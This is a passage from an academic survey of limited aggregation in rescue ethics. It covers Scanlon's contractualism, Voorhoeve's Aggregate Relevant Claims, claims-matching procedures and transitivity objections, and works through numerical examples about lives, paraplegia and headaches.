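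So far this shows only that a rescuer may save the larger group. It is harder to show that the rescuer must. Suppose that A, B and C are on one rock and W, X, Y and Z are on another. In deciding whether to reject a principle that permits saving the three, W has to consider the reasons of A, B and C, and W's own reason balances only one of them. W cannot add the reasons of X, Y and Z, because a person may reject a principle only on their own behalf. It therefore seems that W cannot reasonably reject the principle, even though W is in the larger group.

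Scanlon replies that W has overlooked X, Y and Z, who will live if W's objection succeeds, though A, B and C will die. The reasons of X, Y and Z don't strengthen W's objection, but they weaken the case against it by counterbalancing the reasons of A, B and C. That leaves nothing to set against W's own reason. The same calculation applies to A, who might object to a principle requiring the rescuer to save the four.

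| | W objects to saving the three | A objects to saving the four |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of the objection | W's own life | A's own life |
| Who dies if it succeeds | A, B and C | W, X, Y and Z |
| Who else lives if it succeeds | X, Y and Z | B and C |
| Lives left to set against the objector's | None | Two |
| Result | W can reject the principle | A cannot |

Scanlon accepts that this makes contractualist justification asymmetrical. Reasons against rejecting a principle add up, because anyone who wants to reject it has to consider them all, but reasons for rejecting it do not, because they belong to different people. For example, W can complain of being left to die but cannot complain on behalf of four people.

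The asymmetry seems to make little difference to what a rescuer should do. Suppose, for illustration, that ten cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, and that we can save either one person from death or eleven from paraplegia. One of the eleven objects to a principle that permits saving the life. The other ten people's reasons counterbalance the death, which leaves the objector's own reason unopposed, so we must help the eleven. Adding up the harms would give the same answer. The asymmetry instead affects who has a complaint and what the complaint is about. Scanlon agrees that his view is now closer to utilitarianism, but maintains that the two theories still reach their shared conclusions for different reasons.

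Otsuka's criticism of the tie-breaker also applies to this argument, because W's objection would fail if X, Y and Z were not on the same rock, but it is no longer a problem for Scanlon, who now allows aggregation. Muñoz's criticism is harder to answer. Treating people equally doesn't by itself require that one unmatched reason settle the matter, so Taurek could say he has considered the reasons of all seven people and found that they don't oblige him to save either group.

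### Who is wronged?

In 1967 Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a rescuer who saves the smaller number wrongs nobody. Scanlon's revised view, which he shares with Kumar, is that the rescuer wrongs each member of the larger group, since each could reasonably reject any principle that permitted the choice. Kamm had observed that the wrong seems greater as the larger group grows. On Scanlon's account this is true only because more people are wronged, each with the same complaint as before.

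Zhang thinks that each person's complaint also gets stronger, but for a different reason. Suppose we can save either A or both B and C, and we save A. We have then treated A's life as important enough to justify giving up two others. B's life is just as important, and saving B (together with C) would have meant giving up only one. So if there was good enough reason to save A, there was even better reason to save B. By saving A, we treat B's life as less important, and B can object to this on B's own behalf. If B had been one of a million, we would have insulted B much more, because we would have given up a million lives for A but not one for B.

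Zhang asks for proportion instead of equality when the harms are unequal. A person facing paraplegia has less at stake than a person facing death, so we may give up less for their sake, but not vastly less. If we let a huge number of people become paraplegic to save one life, we break this rule, and each of them can individually complain of it.

Zhang acknowledges that the argument assumes two deaths are a greater loss than one, which Taurek denied. Nobody may complain that the rescuer saved fewer lives overall, but the number of lives at stake helps to show whose life the rescuer undervalued. Taurek has no reason to be persuaded, but a contractualist who accepts that more deaths are worse can explain why a larger group makes each member's complaint more serious.

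Véronique Muñoz-Dardé agrees with Anscombe that nobody is wronged if we save the smaller group. As Scanlon describes her view, this is why we ought to do the most good, and so save the larger group. Parfit and Johann Frick have also suggested that contractualists could appeal to values outside contractualism. Most people think we have reason not to turn the Grand Canyon into a rubbish dump, even apart from what we owe to anyone, and the number of lives saved might matter in a similar way.

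Zhang rejects this because helping people in danger is a central part of what we owe to each other, so a theory of what we owe should determine whom to help. Muñoz-Dardé's version also has trouble with the case that leads many people to limited aggregation, the choice between saving one life and preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia. On her view, the good of saving more people comes into play when the individual claims are tied, as they are between one life and five. In the paraplegia case they are not tied, because the person facing death has the strongest claim and would apparently be wronged if we helped the others.

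### Why the viewers' reasons drop out

If reasons against rejecting a principle can add up, the football audience becomes a problem again, because Jones seems to have to take millions of viewers into account when he objects to a principle that lets the station wait. Scanlon now thinks he should have asked whether the viewers' reasons bear on the decision at all, instead of ruling out all addition. A reason doesn't add the same weight to every decision. It adds to other reasons only if it is relevant, and its relevance depends on more than how much the person stands to gain or lose.

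Scanlon points out that the viewers can complain of more than lost enjoyment. The station has led them to expect an uninterrupted match. They may have planned their evening around it, and if it is a cable station, they may have paid to watch. The station therefore has something like a promise to keep, and we need to know whether it may break the promise in order to help Jones.

On Scanlon's account, the duty to keep promises must allow exceptions, because a person in desperate need could reasonably reject a duty that allowed none. But nobody could rely on a promise if it could be broken whenever that would do a little more good. An acceptable principle lies between these extremes and makes an exception for serious need, though Scanlon doesn't think we can say in advance exactly how serious the need must be.

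The philosopher W. D. Ross would have described such cases as conflicts between a duty to keep one's word and a duty to help, in which we must judge which duty is stronger. Scanlon instead thinks that the principle itself includes the exception. Jones's agony clearly falls under that exception, so the station no longer has any obligation to keep broadcasting. In terms that Scanlon takes from Victor Tadros, the pain *disables* the viewers' reasons rather than outweighing them. If the pain merely outweighed each viewer's reason, the reasons of a million viewers might together outweigh the pain, but disabled reasons have no weight to add together.

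The same viewers count in full when the station has to shut down the transmitter for routine maintenance. The need for maintenance doesn't cancel the station's obligations, so it should do the work when few people are watching, even though each viewer would lose the same fifteen minutes as before. This is an advantage over the idea that missing part of a match is too trivial to count. It also suggests a sensible answer to a variant of the case. If two switches would free Jones equally fast, but one would cut off a town and the other a whole country, the station should surely use the one that affects only the town.

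Scanlon then considers viewers to whom the station has given no assurance. If Jones's pain disables even an obligation to the viewers, he argues, we shouldn't be surprised that it also disables a stranger's bare interest in enjoying the game. But this doesn't follow from his account of promises. When a promise lapses, the person who received it keeps any interest they already had, and a utilitarian can agree that the station owes the viewers nothing while still counting their pleasure. Scanlon needs a separate reason to leave it out. He asks whether we must take a stranger's momentary enjoyment into account when somebody else is in great pain, and he expects us to say no. Many people will, but that judgement doesn't explain why the enjoyment shouldn't count.

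A variant in *Moral categories and consequentialism* supports Scanlon's claim that size isn't all that matters. In this variant, the viewers see what is happening to Jones, mistake it for a slapstick routine and enjoy it very much. They may get more pleasure than the match would have given them, but this seems an even worse reason to leave him there.

### Stamps, paintings and headaches

Zhang offers a fuller account of how a reason can lose its force. A stamp collector needs $900 for a rare stamp and stands to inherit money from a healthy 72-year-old uncle. Improving the collection is normally a reason to do things like take out a loan, but it is no reason at all, not even an easily outweighed one, to hide the uncle's asthma medicine.

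A defender of aggregation might object that this example involves killing and so has no bearing on rescue. Zhang avoids the problem with a variant in which the uncle and another relative are both ill and there is only enough medicine for one. It would be highly objectionable to count the stamp collection as a reason for letting the uncle die. But it would be proper to consider a slight difference in the two patients' chances of survival, which is also a weak reason, so the trouble with the stamps can't just be that they matter so little.

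Zhang explains the difference by distinguishing two mistakes about value. In the first, a parent struggling to provide for a family sells a Rembrandt to a buyer known to want to destroy it. We may think the parent has misjudged how much the painting matters, but the parent could properly weigh the family's needs against it. In the second, someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table has not understood what kind of value it has. On Zhang's view, letting a person die to prevent headaches is the second kind of mistake. In a choice between headaches and a life, the value of the life deprives each headache of its force as a reason.

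Zhang doesn't need to make the common mistake of concluding that a billion headaches are trivial because one is. The headaches may add up to an enormous amount of suffering, but no individual sufferer has a reason that counts against a life.

Zhang's account applies to strangers as easily as to paying customers, so it fills the gap in Scanlon's. It applies less easily to Jones, because his life isn't in danger. To cover him, we would have to say that football can't properly count against the value of relieving agony either. That is plausible, but it is another judgement of the kind the theory was meant to explain.

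### A moral judgement at the foundation

Scanlon concedes that whether a reason is relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question". But contractualism is meant to explain right and wrong in terms of people's reasons for wanting to live under some principles and not others. If we must already know what we owe to the viewers before we can decide whether their reasons count, the explanation is partly circular.

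Scanlon says this does not make the theory circular as long as contractualism can itself answer the questions about relevance. It can answer the question about the station's assurance, because the limits of promises also depend on which principles people could reasonably reject. He admits that it may not be able to answer such questions in general, and that the theory explains less as a result. He offers no comparable derivation for the viewers who have no assurance.

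He also has no general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. Counterbalancing works for three lives against four, but weighing lives against paraplegia requires knowing how many cases of paraplegia balance a death. Scanlon replies that no other theory has a satisfactory answer either. He adds that utilitarians need to measure everyone's happiness on a common numerical scale, while contractualists need only to know whether a reason is sufficient against a particular set of opposing reasons. This is a more modest requirement, but hard cases are the ones in which we can't tell whether a reason is sufficient.

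If Jones's shocks were weak enough, they would no longer excuse the station from its obligations, and the number of viewers would begin to matter. On Scanlon's revised view, we have to judge for ourselves how weak that is. Strict pairwise comparison doesn't require this judgement, because under it the station must free Jones even if he feels only pins and needles, so long as that is worse for him than missing part of the match is for any one viewer.

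## When may smaller claims be added together against a larger one?

Scanlon leaves us to judge case by case which reasons are relevant to a decision. Several philosophers have tried to replace that judgement with a rule, and the idea behind most of their rules goes back to an example of Frances Kamm's. We can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. If we add up the benefits, we must choose the second option, because the cure makes its total slightly larger. Kamm thinks we should not choose whom to save on the basis of the sore throat.

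Under what she calls the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, as Tomlin summarizes it, some gains and losses are too small to include in a decision when much more is at stake for other people. She doesn't deny that curing a sore throat is worth doing, and the same cure could properly decide a choice between two people with coughs.

Not everyone shares Kamm's intuition. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, lists several philosophers who would let a trivial harm break a tie between two lives. But someone who lets a sore throat decide between two equal claims can still deny that any number of sore throats outweighs a life.

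Steuwer considers and rejects two ways to protect the single life without calling any claim irrelevant. The first gives death infinite weight, so no number of headaches outweighs it, but then no number of paraplegias does either. The second puts a ceiling on the total weight of harms of each kind and sets the ceiling for headaches below the value of a life. But severe disabilities then have a ceiling too, and as their total approaches it, each further case adds almost nothing. At some large number *n*, we would have to prevent *n* severe disabilities and one headache rather than *n* + 1 severe disabilities.

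### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The best-known rule comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, who calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five steps.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
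4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighting each claim by its strength.

To write this as a formula, let *s* be the strength of a claim, *m* the strength of the strongest claim competing with it, and *t* a threshold between 0 and 1. Each option then gets a score:

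Score = Σ *s*, over all the claims that the option satisfies and for which *s* ≥ *t* × *m*

We should choose the option with the highest score. Voorhoeve says only that a relevant claim is "sufficiently strong", so a fixed fraction is a simplification, but it lets us see how the rule works.

Suppose that a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim against paraplegia 60 and a claim against a headache 0.001. Suppose also that the threshold is one tenth, so a claim competing with the death must have a strength of at least 10 to count. Claims against paraplegia count, so one case scores 60 and does not outweigh the death, but two cases score 120 and do. A headache falls short by a factor of ten thousand. A billion headaches have a combined strength of a million, as much as ten thousand deaths, but they score zero because each is below the threshold, so we should save the life.

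Whether a headache is relevant depends on the strongest competing claim. If that claim is somebody else's slightly worse headache, with a strength of 0.002, the threshold drops to 0.0002 and ordinary headaches add up as usual.

With a sharp threshold, very similar injuries can count very differently. For example, eleven injuries of strength 10 outweigh a death, but no number of injuries of strength 9.9 does. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) describes a smoother version by Alec Walen, in which a claim gradually loses all its weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens. This removes the sudden jump, but once the gap is wide enough, the number of smaller claims still makes no difference.

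### What a person may keep for themselves

Voorhoeve tries to justify where he draws the line by appealing to what people are permitted to do for themselves.

Suppose P will become paraplegic unless he spends his own resources on preventing it, while a stranger will die unless P spends them on a cure. Both conditions have natural causes, and nobody else can help. Voorhoeve says that it would be admirable of P to save the stranger, but that P may put his own needs first. P may not put his own needs first if he faces only a headache.

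We test whether a claim is relevant by imagining ourselves in the claimant's place, with as much concern for ourselves as morality permits and as little for a stranger as it requires. We then compare the claim with the strongest one against it. If the claimant could permissibly put their own claim first, we can sympathize with their wish to press it, so it is relevant. Otherwise it is irrelevant, because even the claimant should want the stranger to come first. Sympathizing in this sense, which Voorhoeve takes from Adam Smith, means imagining what the claimant could properly want, whatever they actually feel.

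We can build this test into the formula. Suppose people may give their own well-being up to ten times the weight of a stranger's. Then P may put his own claim ahead of a stranger's claim of 100 as long as his is at least 10, so the threshold is one tenth.

The threshold now has a meaning, but it depends on how far morality lets people favour themselves. If morality required complete impartiality, the threshold would rise to one, and only claims as strong as the strongest competing claim would count. If it let us favour ourselves without limit, the threshold would fall to zero, giving full aggregation. Scanlon, in a passage that Van Gils quotes, doubts that we must give up an arm to save a stranger's life. If he is right, Voorhoeve's test implies that enough lost arms can outweigh a death. On the same test, someone who thinks that we must give up the arm has to say that no number of lost arms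 can. It is odd that a stricter duty of self-sacrifice should prevent a hospital from adding together many patients' claims to keep an arm when it weighs them against one patient's claim to be saved from death.

Taurek took a similar step from David's choice to a bystander's, and Parfit rejected it. Voorhoeve is more cautious, because he says only that an official should include P's claim in the sum, not that the official may favour P. He still has to explain why the official should leave out the other claims altogether.

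Julius Schönherr argued this point in 2018. Suppose I may not let a stranger die to cure my headache. This might explain why an official shouldn't cure it either, or treat the two claims as equal. But it doesn't follow that my headache should have no weight. The official could weight it in proportion to its strength, for example by tossing a coin extremely biased in the stranger's favour. To reply that the headache is irrelevant would be to assume what the argument was meant to show.

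Van Gils thinks Voorhoeve can admit that his argument is incomplete. The test identifies which claims are relevant, but he needs a separate argument to show that we should satisfy the stronger claim when the weaker ones are irrelevant. Van Gils suggests that people would agree to such a rule because it settles conflicts efficiently and is easy to teach. But adding up all the claims settles conflicts too. A utilitarian already accepts that one headache sufferer should give way to someone who is dying, and that one-to-one comparison doesn't show whether a billion headache sufferers should.

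John Halstead objected that we fail to sympathize with the headache claims only because we compare them with the death one at a time. Voorhoeve agrees that his test assumes the merits of one-to-one comparison, and he uses it only to explain which departures from the strongest claim are the most serious. He adds that the verdicts about headaches and paraplegia help to justify the rule, which in turn helps to explain them. That is a respectable way to argue in ethics, but we can use the rationale to decide where a threshold belongs only if we already believe that there is one.

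People may also disagree about where the line falls. Van Gils imagines two people who each have to choose between saving one life and saving a million people from blindness. In a private matter, each could fairly say that the decision was theirs to make. An institution that sets a rule for everyone can't say this, because people need to know in advance which claims will count. It would need an agreed procedure for drawing the line, which Voorhoeve's test doesn't provide.

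### When a group contains different claims

In the examples so far, everyone in a group faces the same loss. Real groups are mixed, and Tomlin noticed that this makes the fourth step of Voorhoeve's rule ambiguous. We could compare each claim with the strongest claim in either group, or only with the strongest claim in the opposing group.

Suppose that a claim to be saved from death still has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from losing a leg has a strength of 50, and a claim to be saved from losing a finger has a strength of 5. With a threshold of one tenth, a finger claim is just strong enough to be relevant to a leg claim, but not to a death claim. We can save either group A, in which one person faces death and twenty each face losing a finger, or group B, in which three people each face losing a leg.

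If we judge each claim's relevance against the strongest claim present, the death in group A makes the fingers in the same group irrelevant. Group A scores 100 and group B scores 150, so we should save the three legs. If we judge each claim only against competing claims, we compare the fingers with the legs, and every claim counts. Group A then scores 200 and wins. The first reading seems perverse here, since the presence of a dying person stops us from counting the claims of people we could save along with her. *The Relevance View* (Mann 2020) defends the second reading, although that reading can treat two people with the same injury differently if they are in opposite groups.

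Victor Tadros proposed another approach, called local relevance, in 2019. Instead of sorting claims once and for all, we ask whether each claim is relevant to the particular claim we are setting it against. A finger might not count against a death but still count against a leg in the same group. Van Gils and Tomlin, building on a suggestion by Garrett Cullity, turned this idea into a procedure called sequential claims-matching:

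1. Find the strongest kind of claim. If both groups contain claims of this kind, pair them off and set the pairs aside.
2. If one group has some left over, see whether the relevant claims in the other group outweigh them. If they don't, save the group with the strongest remaining claims.
3. If they do, set aside the remaining strong claims along with just enough of the relevant claims to match them.
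4. Repeat the procedure with whatever is left, until only one group has an unmatched claim or neither has.

In the example, the three legs outweigh the death, so we match the death with two legs. That leaves one leg in group B and twenty fingers in group A. Fingers are relevant to a leg, and twenty fingers outweigh one leg, so we should save group A.

In the next case, the people facing the loss of a finger are in the other group. Group A has one person facing death and two facing the loss of a leg. Group B has three people facing the loss of a leg and twenty facing the loss of a finger. We again match the death with two of the legs in group B, then match group B's third leg with one in group A. This leaves one leg in group A against twenty fingers in group B. The fingers outweigh the leg, so we help group B and let the person in group A die.

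If we have to match claims, the outcome can depend on how we match them. Van Gils also considers Strongest Decides, in which the person with the strongest claim picks the matching that suits them best. The dying person would match the two legs in her own group with two in the other. Only one leg and twenty fingers would then count against her. She would be saved, because the leg is too weak by itself and the fingers are irrelevant to a death.

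Claims also don't always match in whole numbers. Suppose one group contains a person facing death, with a claim of strength 100, and five people facing the loss of a finger, with claims of strength 5 each. The other group contains two people facing paraplegia, with claims of strength 60 each. The death claim matches one and two-thirds of the paraplegia claims, leaving a third of a claim, worth 20. If a finger claim has to be relevant to a whole paraplegia claim, it needs a strength of 6, so the finger claims don't count and we should help the two people facing paraplegia. If it has to be relevant only to the remaining third, it needs a strength of 2, so the finger claims count. Together they are worth 25, which is more than the remaining 20, so we should save the first group.

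Van Gils prefers the second answer and accepts that a very weak claim can then decide the case if only a thousandth of a serious claim is left over. Kamm's sore throat also decides the case, because only the sore throat remains once we have matched the two lives. Van Gils would therefore give up Kamm's intuition.

### A veto for the person with most to lose

Steuwer tries to keep both local relevance and Kamm's intuition. Under his rule, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, we balance relevant claims against each other, starting with the strongest, and an unbalanced claim decides which group we save. But a person with a strong claim may veto any kind of claim that is irrelevant to their own, if counting it would mean they are not saved. A successful veto removes every claim of that kind from both groups.

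In the earlier case, one group faces a death and the loss of two legs, and the other faces the loss of three legs and twenty fingers. If the fingers aren't counted, one leg in the dying person's group is left unmatched and she survives. If they are counted, she dies. She can therefore veto counting them, and we should save her group. When the fingers are in her own group, counting them helps her, so she has no reason to object. She also has no veto if she would lose anyway, because then she can't complain that counting the fingers caused her death. In Kamm's case, the person who would lose because of the sore throat can veto counting it, which restores the tie.

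| Rule | A: death and 20 fingers; B: 3 legs | A: death and 2 legs; B: 3 legs and 20 fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | A | B |
| Strongest claim present sets the bar | B | A |
| Strongest competing claim sets the bar | A | A |
| Sequential claims-matching | A | B |
| Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims | A | A |

Steuwer derives the veto from the idea that we owe a respectful justification to everyone we fail to save. We can tell a dying person that we are busy preventing many people from becoming paraplegic. If we said we were busy preventing headaches, we would trivialize what she stands to lose.

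A defender of full aggregation will say that this sounds insulting because it leaves out the numbers. If a billion headaches really are worse than a death, it is not obviously disrespectful to tell the dying person so. The veto also applies in cases where the insult does not. In the second case in the table, two people who would each lose a leg already balance the death, so the twenty fingers have only a leg to outweigh, and they are relevant to a leg. Steuwer replies that a balanced claim can no longer decide the matter by itself but isn't cancelled, so the dying person can still insist on respect. This is consistent, but it means the same twenty fingers count when they help her and don't count when they would defeat her.

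*Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* likewise combines local relevance with a single test for the whole choice. It argues that neither can capture our intuition about ties by itself without giving up other intuitions.

*Aggregation with Constraints* (Rüger 2020) proposes a more modest theory, in which very strong individual claims sometimes limit our pursuit of the best outcome, much as a right against being killed does in other moral theories. This fits the distinction between better outcomes and duties, but we still need to know which claims are strong enough to act as limits, and against what.

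### Three options

With more than two options, we also have to decide whether a claim can be relevant to one alternative but not to another. The following example adapts one of Mann's and uses the same strengths as before.

| Option | Who is helped | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 person facing death | 100 |
| B | 20 people facing the loss of a leg | 1,000 |
| C | 19 people facing the loss of a leg and 1,000 facing the loss of a finger | 5,950 |

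Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, as Voorhoeve extends it to such choices, a claim is either relevant to the whole choice or not relevant at all. Option A contains a claim against death, so the fingers in option C don't count. This reduces option C to 950, and we should choose option B.

Mann thinks we should compare the options two at a time. Option C beats option A by 950 to 100, even without counting the fingers. When we compare options B and C, the strongest claim concerns a leg, so the fingers count and option C wins by 5,950 to 1,000. Option C therefore beats each of the others. On Mann's account, a reason to help someone is a reason to choose one option *rather than* a particular alternative. The death disables the reason to save fingers when we compare options A and C, but not when we compare B and C.

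This seems the better answer. We won't choose option A anyway, so it is hard to see why its availability should make a thousand fingers count for nothing in the choice between the other two. Voorhoeve could say that respect for the dying person forbids giving the fingers any weight. Mann answers that respect only forbids counting them against *her*, which we aren't doing.

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, raises a related objection that draws on Voorhoeve's rationale. Suppose we can save either one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. Voorhoeve assumes that the fingers would outweigh the paraplegias if nobody were dying, but that losing a finger is irrelevant when a life is at stake. His rule then favours the thousand. In a passage that Van Gils quotes, Privitera points out that we can expect people with weak claims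 to step aside only so that someone with a much stronger claim can be saved. Here the dying person still dies if the billion step aside, because the rule saves the thousand. Van Gils can find no good reply and would restrict the theory to choices between two groups. Comparing the options two at a time doesn't settle this case either, because each option loses to one of the others.

Mann's approach does help with another difficulty, which is how to measure the strength of a claim. She imagines one person, x, and a million others, and measures well-being from 0 for death to 100 for perfect health. In option A, x is healthy and the others have headaches, which puts them at 99. In option B, x dies and the others are healthy. In option C, everyone dies. If we measure each person's claim from the worst that could happen to them, the million others have claims of strength 99 in option A and 100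 in option B. All of these claims are relevant, and option B has the higher total. We would therefore have to let x die to cure headaches, just because option C was also available.

We could instead divide a large claim into steps, so that each of the others has one claim to be alive and a separate, much weaker claim to be free of a headache. Mann then supposes that we could raise x's well-being to any level from 0 to 100. This divides x's claim to life into a hundred claims of strength 1, none stronger than a claim against a headache, so the million headaches again outweigh x's life. But if we compare options A and B directly, x has 100 points at stake and each of the others has one, so the headaches are irrelevant and we should save x.

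### A fixed line

All of these rules make the importance of a claim depend on which other claims it competes with. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a fixed line instead, partly to escape the paradoxes that comparative rules face. They draw it at what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, knowledge and creative work. Claims above the line are all relevant to each other, and claims below it never count against claims above it. Death, paralysis, the loss of a finger and a very bad case of flu are above the line, while liver spots and hangovers are below it. A mild headache is below the line if it comes from eating ice cream too quickly, but above it if it comes from a brain tumour.

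In the example with three options, the fingers count throughout and we should choose option C. We no longer need to ask which claim determines whether smaller claims count. But twenty-one lost fingers, at a strength of 5 each, now outweigh a death, and so does some number of bad cases of flu. Many people drawn to limited aggregation will find this hard to accept. When competing sets of claims fall below the line, the version Liao and Lim prefer lets us satisfy either set, so we could spare one person a liver spot rather than spare a million other people one each.

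## Can limited aggregation avoid contradicting itself?

Most versions of limited aggregation let the weight of a claim depend on which other claims are present, and critics have found many cases where this has strange results. Defenders have good answers to some of these cases, but in others they have to give up a principle that seems obvious.

### From one death to countless headaches

A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but billions of mild headaches are surely worse than one sprained ankle. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) builds a chain of such judgements. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up the scale, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. Norcross then assumes that "worse than" is transitive, which means that whenever A is worse than B, it is also worse than everything that B is worse than. It follows that some number of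 mild headaches is worse than a death.

We can build a similar chain for Aggregate Relevant Claims, again giving a death a strength of 100 and a headache 0.001, with a threshold of one tenth. The chain starts with one death, and each step halves the harm and triples the number of people who face it. Each harm is relevant to the one before, and the total grows by half, so the rule favours the larger group at every step. After seventeen steps, about 129 million people each face something slightly milder than a headache. But when we compare them directly with the dying person, the rule favours the dying person, so its rankings form a circle. Four steps are enough to produce a circle, because by then each harm has a strength of only 6.25 and no longer counts against a death.

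Supporters of pairwise comparison can escape the contradiction by rejecting the top step in the chain, since they think that one death outweighs any number of lesser harms. Norcross doubts that anyone who considers the matter seriously can believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Defenders of limited aggregation can't reject that step, because they already agree that enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death. Objecting that the harms might shrink by ever smaller amounts and never get down to a headache doesn't help either, because we can choose steps that make each harm half as bad as the one before.

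Another way out is to reject transitivity, as Larry Temkin did for many years. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) runs the chain through a single life. He asks audiences whether they would prefer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to choose between two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which the person later forgets. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. By Temkin's estimate, over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second, however long the lives are. But repeating the first choice often enough leads from two years of torture to one extra bite a month, so the two answers conflict if "better than" is transitive.

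This example is awkward for anyone who bases limited aggregation on the separateness of persons. It involves only one person, so separateness can't explain why we refuse to add up the mosquito bites. We may refuse because we are bad at imagining very long times and very large numbers. *Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve 2013) cites psychological research showing that people undervalue saving large numbers from harm.

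Temkin no longer insists that transitivity is the premise to reject. He thinks we must give up the view that a much longer but slightly milder pain is worse, the view that some minor pains never add up to a grave one, or transitivity. He values all three and can't decide which to drop.

Dropping transitivity would create serious problems. We could no longer safely choose among seven cars by comparing two at a time, because a car we had rejected might be better than the eventual winner. Norcross gives a graver example, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people headaches. If the driver's preferences are circular, each option is worse than another, and none of them is permissible.

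The best reply starts from the distinction between better outcomes and duties. Tomlin points out that we shouldn't expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive, even if we are utilitarians. Suppose that giving a prize to A would please the public more than giving it to B, and giving it to B would please them more than giving it to C. But C would be so miserable about losing to A in particular that we should choose C over A. A utilitarian then has to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

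Voorhoeve argues that even a ranking of outcomes can avoid the circle if we describe the options fully. Sparing billions of people a very slight impairment while someone dies is a different option from sparing them when nobody's life is at stake, because the billions' claims are relevant only when no life is at stake. Once we list these as separate options, the ranking is transitive. Temkin objects that we could then no longer compare two options without knowing what else is available. Voorhoeve answers that this is only an inconvenience, and that transitivity matters because it prevents dead ends like the trolley driver's.

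This removes the contradiction, but we can remove any cycle by describing the options more finely. So the strength of the reply depends on how strong the reasons are for thinking that relevance makes a moral difference.

### A year for one person or a minute for everyone

Limited aggregation supports giving one person another year of life rather than giving any number of others another minute each, since a minute is surely irrelevant to a year. Parfit asked in 2003 what would happen if a community of just over a million people faced this choice once for each of its members. If the community always chooses the year, everyone gains one year. If it always chooses the minutes, everyone gains about a million minutes, or nearly two years. Always choosing the year therefore leaves everyone worse off, even though it helps the person with the most at stake each time.

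Each of Parfit's choices makes other people lose exactly one minute, however often the community repeats it. Swallowing fifty painkillers in an hour is different, because each pill, though safe alone, is more dangerous when combined with the others. The painkiller example therefore doesn't support the objection that a series of choices like Parfit's can be wrong even if no single choice in it is.

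Applying the rule to the policy as a whole works better, as Tomlin suggests for health care, where a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to a death. Each member of Parfit's community then compares one year with nearly two, and nobody has a reason to object to the minutes. But the answer depends on how many choices we treat as one policy. Over a thousand such choices, a thousand people could gain a year each, or everyone else could gain less than seventeen hours each, which is too little to count. With a threshold of one tenth, the minutes, which have the larger total, become relevant once the policy covers about 48,000 choices. A hospital that doesn't know how many of these choices lie ahead therefore doesn't know which option to choose today.

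Voorhoeve himself doesn't always favour the person with the most to gain. He considers a hundred people at level 1 on a scale from 0 (an early death) to 100 (a long and healthy life). We can raise one of them by 99 points or all of them by one point, and he would raise them all. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with his rule, because a claim to one point is far too weak to be relevant to a claim to 99.

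### The boat that turns round

Mixed groups cause more trouble. Tomlin argues that Voorhoeve's rule gives unacceptable results for them whether we compare each claim with the strongest claim present or only with the strongest competing claim. We can illustrate his cases by giving a death a strength of 100, a severe impairment 10.2 and a mild impairment 5, and keeping the threshold at one tenth. Ten severe impairments then just outweigh a death, and mild impairments count against severe ones but not against a death.

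The first version judges whether a claim is relevant by comparing it with the strongest claim present. Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either a hundred people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. The claims of the hundred total 500 points and those of the ten total 102, so the crew sets off towards the hundred. Then the crew learns that a dying person is with the hundred. On this view, the crew should now turn around and go to the ten, because the death makes the hundred mild claims irrelevant and leaves that group with 100 points against 102.

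This violates Tomlin's Principle of Addition, according to which adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worthy of rescue. We also can't explain the result as respect for the dying person, since the boat is now leaving that person to die.

Another version of limited aggregation compares each claim only with the strongest competing claim. Suppose group A contains one dying person and group B contains ten people facing severe impairment, and group B wins by 102 to 100. Then one person facing mild impairment joins group A and a billion such people join group B. The strongest claim competing with the newcomer in group A is a severe impairment, so the newcomer's claim counts and group A rises to 105. The billion people's claims are compared with a death, so they don't count and group B stays at 102. We should now save group A, even though group B gained a billion times as many people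 with the same claim. This violates Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight in deciding whom to save.

Tomlin tries to repair the rule by making every claim count if it is at least as strong as some other claim that counts. But suppose we can either save one dying person or spare a great many people a mild impairment. We should save the dying person. Now add someone facing the same mild impairment to the dying person's side. The added claim is relevant to the equally mild claims on the other side, so all the mild claims count and the larger group wins. Tomlin gave up the standard version of limited aggregation because of these cases, and he fears that no rule of this kind can satisfy both principles.

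The best response is to match claims in stages, as Tadros, Van Gils and Tomlin later proposed. In the lifeboat case, the severe impairments match the death, and the hundred mild impairments then decide the matter, so the boat keeps going. In the other case, the billion people's claims decide it. Tomlin's main worry about this approach is that when the stronger claims on both sides match exactly, a single mild headache could decide which of two groups lives, even if each group has hundreds of thousands of people. Kamm's sore throat example raises the same worry.

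Hospital budgets raise a further difficulty, because a hospital rarely has to choose between two fixed groups. Tomlin imagines a hospital with a million dollars, two patients who need life-saving operations costing $500,000 each, and a billion people who need headache pills costing a tenth of a cent each. Voorhoeve says that two claims compete only if we can't satisfy both. This hospital can satisfy any two of these claims, so strictly speaking his rule doesn't apply.

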